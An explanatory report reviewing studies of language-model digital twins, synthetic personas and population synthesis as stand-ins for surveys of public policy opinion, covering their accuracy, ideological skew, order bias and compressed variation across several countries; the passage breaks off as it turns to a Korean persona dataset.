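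The correlation improved more. It measures whether people who score higher on a question also have higher-scoring twins. A correlation of 0.20 is weak because the twins' answers account for about 4% of the differences between people.

Peng and colleagues give an example of how the correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. In both cases each answer is off by one point. Only the full twins get the order right, but their average is 4 instead of 3. A council could use twins like these to guess who is more likely to object to a plan, but the twins wouldn't improve its estimate of how strong the objections are.

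The Stanford study reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure just by agreeing with statements that nearly everyone agrees with. Columbia's measure is closer to what a planner needs, because it tests whether the twins capture differences between residents.

The twins' average answers were not very reliable either. They differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from a survey of about ten people. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the twins' data, but no set-up got the average correlation above 0.23.

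### Five distortions and the people modelled worst

Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions. The first two, insufficient individuation and stereotyping, are closely related. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answers differed on average by 0.252 from the real person's, by 0.175 from those of a model given no information about that person, and by only 0.132 from those of a persona built from demographics alone. Some of the gap between twin and person comes from ordinary human inconsistency, which no twin could predict. Even so, a twin given 500 of someone's answers mostly responded like a typical member of that person's demographic group. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

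The paper calls uneven accuracy across groups "representation bias". The twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, for people at the extremes of religious attendance, and for people with strong political views than for moderates. A council using the twins would therefore get its worst predictions for poorer residents and those with the strongest political views.

The ideological biases matter most for policy. The twins' answers showed more willingness than those of their human counterparts to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, and more support for government regulation of fees and surcharges. They also showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern about targeted advertising. A simulated consultation with these biases would overstate support for a new tax or regulation, and would probably understate unease about a new technology.

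Hyper-rationality, the last distortion, showed up mostly in consumer and laboratory tasks. The twins tended to have perfect knowledge where people had gaps, and they did not reproduce some well-known quirks in how people choose between products. They showed no default effect (the tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected) in a new experiment, but showed a strong one in a classic experiment that was probably in the model's training data. A vendor's success on famous experiments is therefore weak evidence that its twins can predict how people will respond to a proposal that nobody has surveyed before.

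The overall correlation of 0.20 probably overstates how well twins predict policy opinion, because it averages over very different topics. Correlations were higher for personality, reasoning and people's interactions with technology, and lower for politics and for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable.

### When the record matches the question

Park and colleagues have since revised their paper, partly in response to Columbia's. The new version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares twins built from interviews, from survey answers and from both. Peng and colleagues had complained that they could not tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions, so Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar.

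Twins built from interviews matched people's answers 69.4% of the time in the new test. This was hardly better than in 2024, although removing the overlapping questions may have made the test harder. Twins built from survey answers did equally well. In 2024, interview twins did clearly better, but that test hid every answer in the same category as the question, while the new one hid only the answers to the questions being asked. Combining interviews and surveys added about three points.

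The combined twins also avoided the most serious problem Columbia found, because they resembled their own person more than they resembled a model with no personal information. In a check on 200 participants, they gave the same answer as the person 73% of the time and the same answer as the model 64% of the time. For demographic personas, which were closer to the model, the figures were 61% and 75%.

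| | Demographic personas | Interview and survey twins | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers (standard deviation, people = 1) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of effects in five psychology experiments (people = 1) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Across eight such measures, the richer records closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic personas and real people. The first three rows concern social and political attitudes, and the third deserves the most attention in policy work. Even the best-informed twins' opinions followed ideology more closely than real people's do. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst modelled ideological groups shrank from 7.9 points to 5.2, which is about the size of the gap in people's own consistency.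 The extra information did not help on the economic games, where people decide how to split or invest money.

The newer model may explain part of the difference from Columbia's results, but Peng and colleagues tried several models and gained little. A better explanation is how closely the twins' records matched the questions. The Stanford survey twins had a person's answers to some General Social Survey questions and had to predict the others. Columbia's twins had mostly personality, reasoning and economic tests, and had to predict reactions to hiring algorithms and news articles. Park and colleagues suggest that surveys predict attitudes well because the known answers are similar to the ones being predicted, and warn that an interview about fashion would be of little use for questions about exercise. To predict a resident's view of a bus lane, their answers to last year's transport survey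 would probably be more useful than their life story.

Such records are expensive. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that both groups had to collect data specially for building twins. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in all. Twins like these therefore make sense only if they will be used to answer many different questions.

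Toluna and Qualtrics already sell synthetic panels built from survey data, and Simile builds twins of real people for companies to question, according to *Necessary for What?* (2026). Three of the Stanford researchers, including Park, co-founded Simile after collecting the data. The paper also proposes a check that buyers could ask for, which is to give each twin somebody else's record and measure how much its accuracy drops. If it hardly drops, the personal data adds very little and there is no good reason to hand it over.

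### Personality in the persona

Many builders add personality traits to make synthetic people seem less alike. The usual choice is the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Stanford's participants wrote paragraphs about their personality and background. In 2024, personas built from these paragraphs predicted Big Five scores much better than demographic personas did, with normalized correlations of 0.75 and 0.55, but they did no better on the General Social Survey. With the newer model, the advantage on personality nearly disappeared. The paragraph personas' answers also matched a demographic stereotype about 16 percentage points more often than they matched the person who wrote the paragraph.

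Measured traits seem more useful, at least for psychological questions. Personality tests supplied 279 of the 500 answers in Columbia's twins. For feelings of lacking control, using the full record raised the correlation between twin and person from 0.11 to 0.56, a much larger gain than for most outcomes. But neither group tested the effect of adding trait scores alone, so their results don't show how much those scores would improve a prediction about, say, a bus lane.

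Models also seem to give people a personality when the persona doesn't mention one. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) carried out a psychometric audit, which checks whether answers fit together the way real people's answers do. They gave 37 models profiles of Lithuanian employees, with details such as age, education, job role and employer size but no personality traits. The models answered 68 questions about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change, and the researchers compared their answers with those of 263 real employees.

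The synthetic employees were too moderate and too consistent. They avoided the ends of the scale, and the typical spread of one person's answers was 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for real employees. They also distinguished less between related concepts. In the synthetic data, 67% of the pairs were too strongly correlated to count as separate, compared with 33% in the real data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model forms one general impression of the person, such as "hardworking", and fits every answer to it, but they have not tested this hypothesis.

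The best model scored 0.81 on the audit's overall measure, which runs from 0 to 1. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. A simple statistical generator that used no language model, only the answer patterns of the other 163 employees, scored 0.82. The overall measure combines several others, and *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up, lists changes to some of the audit's published numbers, so the 0.01 gap between the model and the generator means nothing. The larger problem is that the synthetic data worked poorly for prediction. A formula for predicting work performance explained 28% of the variation among real employees when the researchers fitted it to other real employees. When they fitted it to synthetic ones, it did worse on average than predicting the same performance for everyone.

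The audit does not support every complaint about stereotyping. When the researchers changed only whether a persona was a manager, the answers shifted by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and other employees. Changing only the persona's gender had little effect on the answers, and the real employees showed no gender difference either.

Adding detail did not consistently raise the average score, which was 0.67 with only age and gender, 0.61 with role and education added, and 0.70 with the full profile. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found something similar with Americans' answers to 31 questions from the World Values Survey. Personas with up to eight demographic facts did not clearly improve the overall match compared with using no persona, and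 often made it worse, though the two models they tested were small.

The audit covers one sample of employees and workplace questions, so it isn't direct evidence about policy opinions. But synthetic answers are too consistent on policy as well. Suchecki and Florès compared real and synthetic Europeans and also found that real people's answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, while synthetic answers varied along about five. A simulated public like this would contain too few people with unexpected combinations of views, such as a keen driver who supports the bus lane.

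### Details the model makes up

The facts in a digital twin come from a real person. Builders who can't afford interviews often let a model write the missing parts of the persona. This practice produced the simulated election in which every state voted Democratic. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* shows where the skew comes from by comparing four kinds of persona that differ in how much the model wrote.

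The simplest personas contain only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. For the second kind, the model adds facts such as income and occupation, mostly from fixed lists. For the third, it also adds subjective details, including Big Five scores, quirks, lifestyle, ideology and party. For the last, it writes a free description. Li and colleagues generated about a million personas with six models and used them to simulate the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. The census-only personas came closest to the real results. The simulated results drifted left even for 2016 and 2020, though the real results of those elections were probably in the models' training data.

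The invented people were also too cheerful. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common in their descriptions, while hardship was largely missing. Li and colleagues think this helps to explain the drift, especially on social issues. A simpler cause may be that the model can create too many Democrats when it fills in ideology and party, before anyone asks a question. The experiment introduced the Big Five scores together with ideology and party, so it can't show that invented personality traits cause the drift on their own.

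Besides the election questions, which bear directly on political opinion, Li and colleagues asked about consumer and lifestyle choices. As the model wrote more of each persona, the personas increasingly preferred an expensive green car to a cheaper, less green one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The study had no real people's answers to these questions, so the results show that the personas' answers changed but not which version was closer to the public.

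Several prompts that asked for neutrality gave much the same results as the original instructions. One model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right instead, so no standard correction would work here either. A builder with only census data would do better to leave the rest of the persona blank than to have a model fill it in.

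## Policy choices in Brazil, France and Chile

People can support every proposal in a survey, but a government with a limited budget needs to know which ones they would put first. Researchers have collected that information by showing people two proposals at a time and asking which they prefer. Two studies have used such choices to test language models. In the first, models helped to estimate what a whole group wanted. In the second, the simulated public had a much narrower range of preferences than the real one. The studies seem to conflict, although both used data from the same Brazilian website.

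### Choosing between two proposals

*Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) describes the Brazilian website Brazucracia and its French counterpart, MonProgramme2022. Shortly before each country's 2022 presidential election, the sites let visitors build their own programme from proposals in the candidates' programmes, 67 in Brazil and 120 in France, without showing which candidate had made each proposal.

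The basic measure of a proposal's popularity is its win rate:

*win rate = times people chose the proposal ÷ times it appeared in a pair*

The most popular proposals in Brazil were a higher minimum wage, a universal minimum income and investment in managing the public health service. A low win rate shows only that people usually preferred the alternative, not that they opposed the proposal. The proposals didn't include prices, so the choices don't show what people would give up to pay for them.

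The visitors were volunteers, mostly left-leaning and highly educated, and 72% of those in France and 61% of those in Brazil were men. Their priorities may be quite different from those of the rest of their country, so a model that predicts their choices well may not predict the wider public's.

### Training models on Brazilian choices

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used 8,719 choices made by 267 visitors to Brazucracia. "Augmented democracy" is Hidalgo's idea that citizens could have software agents express their views on individual policies, instead of having to choose between whole party programmes. Such an agent would have to predict its owner's views on proposals the owner has never looked at.

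They fine-tuned six models, training them further on examples of the task. Each example described a visitor by age, sex, education, location and political leaning, then gave two proposals and the visitor's choice. Every pair appeared in both orders, because models often choose an option because of its position. The examples came from half of the visitors, and the models then predicted the choices of the other half from their descriptions alone.

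Llama 2 was right 77% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70%, and Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B 69% each. Guessing would score 50%, and BERT, an older and much smaller model, scored about the same.

Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always choose their own side's proposals. When left-wing visitors chose between a proposal from Lula's programme and one from outside it, the rule was right 71% of the time and all six models at least 80%. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved left-wing visitors choosing proposals from Jair Bolsonaro's programme. The models also got 65% to 77% of choices right when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

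So the models had learned something besides party loyalty, but it may just have been which proposals nearly everyone likes. Both halves of the visitors chose among the same 67 proposals, and each proposal appeared about 130 times in the training half, which is enough to learn this. A rule that always picks the more popular proposal needs no persona or language model, and it would have been a harder test than the bundle rule. In the Chilean data described below, a rule of this kind predicts 68% of choices correctly.

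### Thirteen volunteers and a model

The group-level result matters most for public bodies. Gudiño and colleagues treated the 267 visitors as the population, drew random samples from it, and compared proposals' win rates in each sample with those in the population. They measured the match with R², the share of the variation in win rates across proposals in the population that the sample's win rates explain.

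A 5% sample contains 13 people and gives a low R², about 30%, because each proposal appears only about 13 times. For a proposal with a true win rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 13), or about 14 points, so chance can easily make a popular proposal look unpopular.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on the sample's choices, had them predict the choices of about 51 other visitors, and added these predictions to the real data. R² rose to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the improvement was only 7 to 10 points. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which includes the study, reports a benefit for samples below about 30%.

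The predictions probably help, despite containing no new opinions, because the model uses the proposals' wording. A simple count treats "strengthen the national vaccination program" and "strengthen the popular pharmacy program" as unrelated, but a model can use what it has learned about one to predict choices about the other. It also has some information from its original training about which policies tend to be popular. Both would reduce the effect of chance in a tiny sample, but they would help less in a larger sample, where chance has less effect.

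The personal descriptions seem to have contributed less than the real choices. Changing which demographic facts the models received made little difference to the estimates. The estimates were worse, especially with larger samples, when the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a summary of the favourite candidate's proposals instead of fine-tuning it on real choices.

However, R² can be high even when a model's estimates are far from the real values. Suppose three proposals have real win rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, and a model estimates 90%, 50% and 10%. R² is 100%, because the estimates are in the right order and, like the real rates, evenly spaced. A ministry could use them to rank the proposals, but would greatly overestimate how often people prefer the first.

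All six models were also more accurate for left-wing visitors than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for non-graduates, even when Gudiño and colleagues trained them on equal numbers from each group. Gudiño-Rosero therefore argues that developers should ask whom a digital twin is accurate for, and does not recommend handing political decisions to autonomous agents.

### The same kind of choice without training

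In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) gave models a persona and asked them to choose, without fine-tuning them. The personas came from 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults who had used the two election websites, and from 1,991 Chilean adults who in 2019 had used Chilecracia, a similar site with 90 proposals.

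Each persona included only the person's age, sex and numerical position on a left–right scale. The prompt was in the country's language and told the model to answer as someone living there at the time. The model then received the same 20 pairs of proposals as the real person. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families.

For Chile, the researchers compared how well the AI matched each person's choices with how well much simpler methods based on human data did. The simpler methods learned from each person's first 18 choices, and the comparison used the last two.

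| Method | Chilean choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% |
| Language models with personas | 53.0–61.4% |
| A map of people's earlier choices | 66.2% |
| Popularity of each proposal | 67.9% |
| The two proposals and the person's demographics | 68.7% |

The popularity of each proposal predicted people's choices more accurately than any of the simulations did. Adding demographics raised accuracy by less than one point. The comparison is slightly unfair because the simple methods had real choices to learn from and the language models had none. But a ministry that has such data could use the simple methods too.

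### A map of preferences

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia drew a flat map to see how varied the simulated public was. A small neural network gives each person and each proposal a position on the map, then adjusts the positions until they predict who chose what. People with similar choices generally end up close together, so a public with more varied priorities spreads out more across the map.

The researchers made one map from the real choices and another from the simulated ones. They rotated, resized and shifted the simulated map until its proposals were as close as possible to the same proposals on the real map. They then compared how widely the people were scattered on each map.

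In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was 0.4% to 6.2% of the variance among real people in Chile, 2.5% to 4.3% in Brazil and 8.6% to 10.5% in France. This means that simulated people were typically 6% to 32% as far from their group's average position as real people were from theirs.

These percentages are approximate because the network starts from random positions. When the researchers repeated the process 30 times, one model's average for France was about 21%. All 270 simulated maps from these runs still had less variance than the matching human map.

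The personas also made it inevitable that the models' answers would vary somewhat less than real people's. The 1,991 Chileans had only 607 different combinations of age, sex and political position. With its randomness switched off, a model would answer a question the same way for everyone who shared a combination, though real people who share one often disagree. Switching the randomness on barely increased how much the answers varied.

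Resizing the maps may also exaggerate the compression. When two maps arrange the proposals differently, the best fit comes from shrinking the second one, much as a trend line flattens when two things are only weakly related. This shrinking also moves the simulated people closer together. The results fit this pattern. The simulated people were most spread out in France, where the distances between proposals matched the human map best (correlations of 0.24 to 0.31), and least spread out in Chile, where the match was worst (0.02 to 0.14).

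The variance is therefore probably low both because the simulated people differ too little and because their choices on different proposals are related in the wrong way. Studies with more direct measures, such as Ziaei's comparison of survey answers, also found that simulated people differ too little, so there is little doubt about that error. But a figure such as 4% doesn't reliably measure how much human disagreement the simulation reproduces.

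### Which proposal comes first

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then swapped the order of the two proposals in every pair. Between 12.3% and 31.2% of the models' choices changed, even though the person and the proposals were the same.

Navarrete and colleagues found that people are inconsistent too. When visitors to the election websites ordered the same pair of proposals again, they reversed their order 21% of the time in France and 11% in Brazil. Swapping the proposals changed 12% to 26% of the models' choices in France, which is similar to the human rate, and 18% to 30% in Brazil, which is clearly higher.

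The models' inconsistency does more damage because it favours proposals according to their order. In Brazil, when Gemma was given the person's political position, it changed 28% of its choices after the order of the proposals was reversed. The study's figures imply that in nearly all of these cases it had picked whichever proposal came first. If a ministry always listed a hospital programme before a road programme, and the model's other choices split evenly, the hospitals would win by 64% to 36% although the model had no real preference. Qwen also favoured the first proposal, while Ministral favoured the second.

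This preference for the first option can make a model look much more accurate than it is. The public data files for France and Brazil always list the person's chosen proposal first. In that order, the same Gemma set-up agreed with 72% of the Brazilians' choices, but with the order reversed it agreed with 45%, which is worse than guessing. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia therefore averaged over both orders, which gave individual agreement of 57% to 64% in Brazil and 65% to 69% in France.

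Fine-tuning on both orders doesn't fully stop a model's answers from changing with the order. Of the models that Gudiño and colleagues trained, only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon gave the same answer in both orders more than 70% of the time.

### A scale without labels

The personas gave each person's political position only as a number, such as 3/10, without indicating which end of the scale was the left. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia added a short label identifying 1 as the extreme left and the highest number as the extreme right, then reran one model, Qwen3-32B.

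| Effect of labelling the scale | Chile | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that changed | 28.1% | 20.5% | 22.4% |
| Gain in individual agreement (points) | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Correlation between simulated and real left–right divisions | −0.44 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.77 |
| Size of the simulated divisions (real = 1) | 2.3 → 2.7 | 0.7 → 1.6 | 0.6 → 1.4 |

The first two rows average over both orders of the proposals, and the last two use the original order. The correlation compares how much more the right liked each proposal than the left did, among real and simulated people. In Chile it was negative before the change, so proposals that appealed more to the real right tended to appeal more to the simulated left. The label made the correlation positive in Chile and raised it in the other two countries. In all three, it also made the simulated left and right disagree more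 strongly than the real left and right did.

The label made the simulated public's politics look more realistic, but it improved predictions about individuals much less. Qwen matched about 56% of the Chileans' choices without any information about politics and about 57% with a properly labelled political position. In France and Brazil, the gain in agreement appeared only when the chosen proposal came first, and agreement fell by about six points when it came second. The variance of the simulated Chileans, which was only 6.2% of the human level in the original order, dropped to 1.6%. With the label, swapping the order of the proposals changed 37.5% of choices in France and 43.1% in Brazil, more than in any of the earlier tests.

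The researchers chose this model and this change after seeing the first results, so other models may respond differently. But a few words that most builders would consider minor changed at least a fifth of the answers in every country. Anyone who publishes a simulated result should include the exact prompt.

### How both results can be true

The two studies agree that models do poorly without training on real choices. Before fine-tuning, the models that Gudiño and colleagues used always chose the first proposal. They produced good results after the researchers trained them on hundreds or thousands of real decisions about the same proposals.

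The studies also measured different things. Gudiño and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate totals, which can still rank options correctly despite variance compression. For example, if 60% of real people prefer hospitals to roads, a model in which everybody prefers hospitals still puts hospitals first. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia studied the differences between people, which such a model leaves out.

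In Brazil, the untrained models' rankings of the proposals had an average correlation of 0.31 to 0.55 with the human ranking, so they explained about 10% to 30% of the variation in it. The best of the three models did about as well as the 13 volunteers in the smallest Brazilian sample. This comparison is approximate because the two studies used different groups of visitors and slightly different measures of popularity. But on these figures, a ministry could match the untrained simulation by asking 13 people, and fine-tuning a model on their answers could then raise the share explained from 30% to 75%.

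### What a ministry would get wrong

A ministry that used a small random sample and a fine-tuned model to rank 60 public spending proposals would probably get the top and bottom of the list about right. It could still be badly wrong about how far ahead the favourites were, and its predictions would be least accurate for conservatives and people without degrees. If it surveyed 13 people and predicted the answers of another 51, it would still have only 13 respondents.

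Even a perfectly accurate overall ranking can hide disagreement between groups. On the Brazilian site, health policies aimed at women, LGBTQIA+ people, disabled people and other vulnerable groups ranked 31st out of 67, with a win rate of 58% among left-wing visitors and 21% among right-wing ones. From the overall rank alone, the ministry could mistake this split for mild interest. It would need separate estimates for each side to see the difference, and the estimate for the right would be less reliable.

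Untrained personas would cause more serious mistakes. The ranking would depend partly on which proposal the ministry had listed first in each pair. The favourites would usually seem too far ahead, because simulated people agree with one another too much. In Chile, the simulated gaps in popularity between proposals were 1.3 to 2 times the real ones. The ministry could also misjudge who opposed each proposal. With the unlabelled scale in Chile, it might have tried to win over the side that already preferred its plan. With the labelled scale, it would have expected much more political conflict than there really was.

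These results may not apply to the strongest commercial models. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that others could rerun the same versions. The largest had about 32 billion parameters. Larger models were not consistently better in their tests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did little to improve Columbia's digital twins, but stronger models could still do better on policy choices. Gudiño and colleagues fine-tuned even older models. A ministry could test a model itself by collecting a few hundred real choices, keeping some of them hidden from the model, and checking whether it predicts those better than a simple count of which proposals are popular.

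## Local planning data for US states, French districts and South Korea

A national ministry can collect a few hundred real choices to check a model against, but a planner who needs figures for single neighbourhoods has less real data because surveys rarely reach many people in any one place. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a large US government health survey, has about one record for every 700 adults in Colorado. A neighbourhood of 3,000 adults would have about four respondents, far too few to estimate how many people there lack health insurance.

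Planners usually work around this with population synthesis, which fits the survey's records to each area's census totals. A language model can write the survey records or answer questions as the resulting synthetic residents. Either way, the residents' ages and incomes can match the census while their answers are badly wrong.

### Writing a health survey from memory

Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026), in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, tested whether GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could write substitute BRFSS records for Colorado and Mississippi, two states that differ a lot in income, education and health. They worked in five steps:

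1. They asked each model for records representative of the state's adults in 2023, 75 at a time, because larger batches came back cut off or malformed. Each record had 14 answers, covering demographics, insurance, general health, chronic conditions and habits such as smoking. The prompt gave the answer codes but no real records or percentages.
2. They dropped records with invalid codes and continued until they had as many as the real survey, 6,220 for Colorado and 3,044 for Mississippi.
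3. For each census tract, an area the size of a neighbourhood, they used iterative proportional fitting to weight the records to the Census Bureau's totals for age, sex, race, income and education.
4. They turned the weights into whole people by copying records. Each copy kept its health answers and got a home tract. This produced 4.4 million synthetic adults in Colorado and 2.2 million in Mississippi.
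5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 with the real survey records, so that any difference between the populations came from the records alone.

The fitting only decides how many copies of each record a tract gets. It never checks the health answers on them.

### Insurance, general health and a group that disappeared

To measure the errors, Anderson and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of percentages are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common:

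*JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)*

P and Q are the real and simulated percentages, M is their average, and KL(P, M) is the sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) over all the answers. The scores look small even when the errors are large. If people split evenly on a yes/no question, a model scores 0.007 if it puts yes at 60%, 0.03 at 70%, and 0.13 at 88%.

The first two columns below average both models and both states.

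| | Model-written records | The same records after fitting | Real records after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 0.129 | 0.104 | 0.002 or less |
| Diabetes | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.001 or less |
| Income | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| General health | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| Body mass index | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.001 or less |
| Flu vaccination | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.041 |

The real records have an advantage here because they came from the survey used as the benchmark, but they still did worse than the written ones on flu vaccination.

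The models captured the broad contrast between the states, making Coloradans healthier than Mississippians, but they slightly exaggerated the gap. Health insurance was by far the least accurate variable, before and after fitting. Anderson and colleagues describe its divergence after fitting as the lowest, but their table shows it was the highest. Gemini put too many people on employers' plans, and GPT put too many on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Both generated far too few uninsured people, and GPT generated none.

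Fitting can't add the missing uninsured people, because it only reweights existing records and GPT's records contain none. A health department using GPT's population to plan free clinics would find no uninsured patients in either state.

Fitting can also make an accurate figure less accurate, as it did for body mass index. Suppose half of a state's adults have low incomes, and 45% of them are obese, compared with 25% of everyone else. The overall obesity rate is 35%. A model generates records in which 75% of people have low incomes, and 40% of them are obese, compared with 20% of everyone else, which also gives 35%. When fitting corrects the low-income share to 50%, the obesity rate falls to 30%. The original total was right only because having too many low-income people offset the low obesity rates within each group, and fitting corrected only the income error.

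### How the errors reached the map

Anderson and colleagues then compared tracts. They calculated the correlation between each synthetic population's figures and outside estimates for the same places.

| Correlation across tracts | Real survey records | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or poor health, Colorado | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Fair or poor health, Mississippi | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
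| Insurance coverage, Colorado | 0.59 | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| Insurance coverage, Mississippi | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The census data probably explain much of the health maps' impressive results, including those in Mississippi, where both models did better than the real survey. Poor health is more common in older and poorer places, and the fitting put the right number of older and poorer people in every tract. The models only had to reflect that such people tend to be less healthy.

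The outside estimates for health also made the test easier. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention produced them with a statistical model that predicts local health partly from residents' demographics and uses the same 2023 survey, so some of the agreement reflects similar assumptions in the two methods. The insurance estimates come from a different survey, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the models' maps of insurance were close to useless.

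A high correlation doesn't mean the level is right either. In Colorado, both models underestimated fair or poor health. A county could use their maps to decide which neighbourhoods to visit first, but it would plan for too few patients if it relied on their estimates.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the written records could supplement a real survey but not yet replace one. They deliberately kept the prompt minimal, so better guidance might help. Running totals like those Jones and colleagues used wouldn't solve the problem, since a planner who has a published figure for uninsured residents doesn't need a model to estimate it. Because the BRFSS is a prominent public survey, the models had probably learned something about it in training, and a little-known local survey could be harder for them.

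### Exact residents in France

The other approach builds the simulated residents without a language model and uses one only to generate their answers. In *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling*, Petit and Pachot (2025) describe such a system from their employer, the French company Emotia. The system needs published totals but no survey records.

The builder writes rules for each person, such as that no child is retired, and rules for the whole population, such as the share of people living in each municipality. A solver, a program that searches for combinations satisfying all the rules, creates people in batches, and each batch makes up for shortfalls in the earlier ones.

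Percentages rarely convert to whole numbers of people, so the system rounds each target down and gives the leftover places to the categories with the largest remainders. For 100 people and targets of 47.6%, 31.3% and 21.1%, it starts with 47, 31 and 21, then adds the one remaining person to the first category. Each category's final target differs from its exact share by less than one person.

In a test on the Mulhouse district, the population exactly matched its targets for municipality, gender, employment and political orientation, but had an average error of 4.9% on age. It did match the table of age by municipality, which suggests that rounding had made the official figures slightly inconsistent.

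The system can more or less guarantee the totals that the builder supplies, as long as they are consistent, but not combinations that no published table contains. For example, if the statistics give the share of renters and the share of people without a car, but not the share of renters without a car, the builder has to assume how much the two groups overlap.

Emotia used the method to create about 100,000 simulated people for 570 communes, the smallest French local authorities, around Lyon, Saint-Étienne and Roanne. That is about 175 people per commune, though Petit and Pachot also give the total as "more than 55000". A language model can then answer questions as each of these people, on topics such as a company's local image or the preservation of heritage. Petit and Pachot report no comparison of these answers with the views of real residents.

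### Opinions without a guarantee

Emotia's polling product, Pollitics, does the same with the populations of dozens of countries. The user enters a yes/no question. The model then gives each synthetic person's probability of answering yes, no or don't know, and the software draws an answer from those probabilities.

To show why exact totals matter, Petit and Pachot invented 100,000 voters whose choices depended on their age and location. Synthetic samples with the wrong mix of ages and places gave badly wrong results, while samples with the right mix had almost no error. But the experiment gave every synthetic voter exactly the right voting probabilities for their age and location. With real questions, the language model has to supply those probabilities, and they may not be accurate. Exact totals give each group its correct share of the overall result, but they don't correct errors in the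 simulated support within each group.

The evidence that the simulated opinions are accurate comes from the makers. Petit and Pachot say the results have been close to human polls on broad questions that don't depend on recent news. Their example is one Ipsos question, about whether people should be able to take refuge abroad from war or persecution. They used a setting that pushes the model's probabilities further from the middle. One close match proves very little when there were several settings and many published polls to choose from.

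*LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (Sinacola, Pachot and Petit, 2025) reports a fuller test with less favourable results. Language models predicted the answers of 384 people to 30 yes/no questions from the World Values Survey. The best two, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 71% of the time. An older statistical method trained on 1% of the survey, roughly 940 people, did equally well. Smaller language models averaged 68% for Europeans but 54% for people in the Middle East, and 66% for Roman Catholics but 55% for Muslims. Random guessing would score 50%. Petit and Pachot nonetheless present the ability to question hard-to-reach minorities as a benefit of their system.

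In the country of Georgia, the company worked with a university on Business and Technology University and Pollitics' *AI-Based Polling with Synthetic Population Modeling* (2026). The partners wanted to demonstrate the method's validity there, but chose a topic, trust in AI, on which they say no reliable data existed. They put each question to 400 synthetic Georgians under four settings. One question was whether AI systems usually make fair decisions:

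| Setting | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 29.5% | 48.5% | 22.0% |
| Persona and extra randomness | 29.8% | 46.2% | 24.0% |
| Persona and background summary | 38.2% | 43.2% | 18.6% |
| Persona, background summary and extra randomness | 41.8% | 36.2% | 22.0% |

The background summary contained facts and common viewpoints that GPT-4o compiled for the person's demographic group. Most simulated Georgians with an opinion distrust AI's fairness in the first three rows and trust it in the last, although the demographics are equally good in all four. For two of the other four questions, the leading answer also depended on the settings. The partners published the third row as their main result, but nobody can tell whether it is the best without a real survey.

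### A Korean panel against a real survey

South Korea has the direct comparison that the French and Georgian projects lack. Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas-Korea is a large collection of invented Koreans, with demographics that follow official statistics and life stories written by a language model. Hugging Face's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* promotes each one as "demographically accurate".

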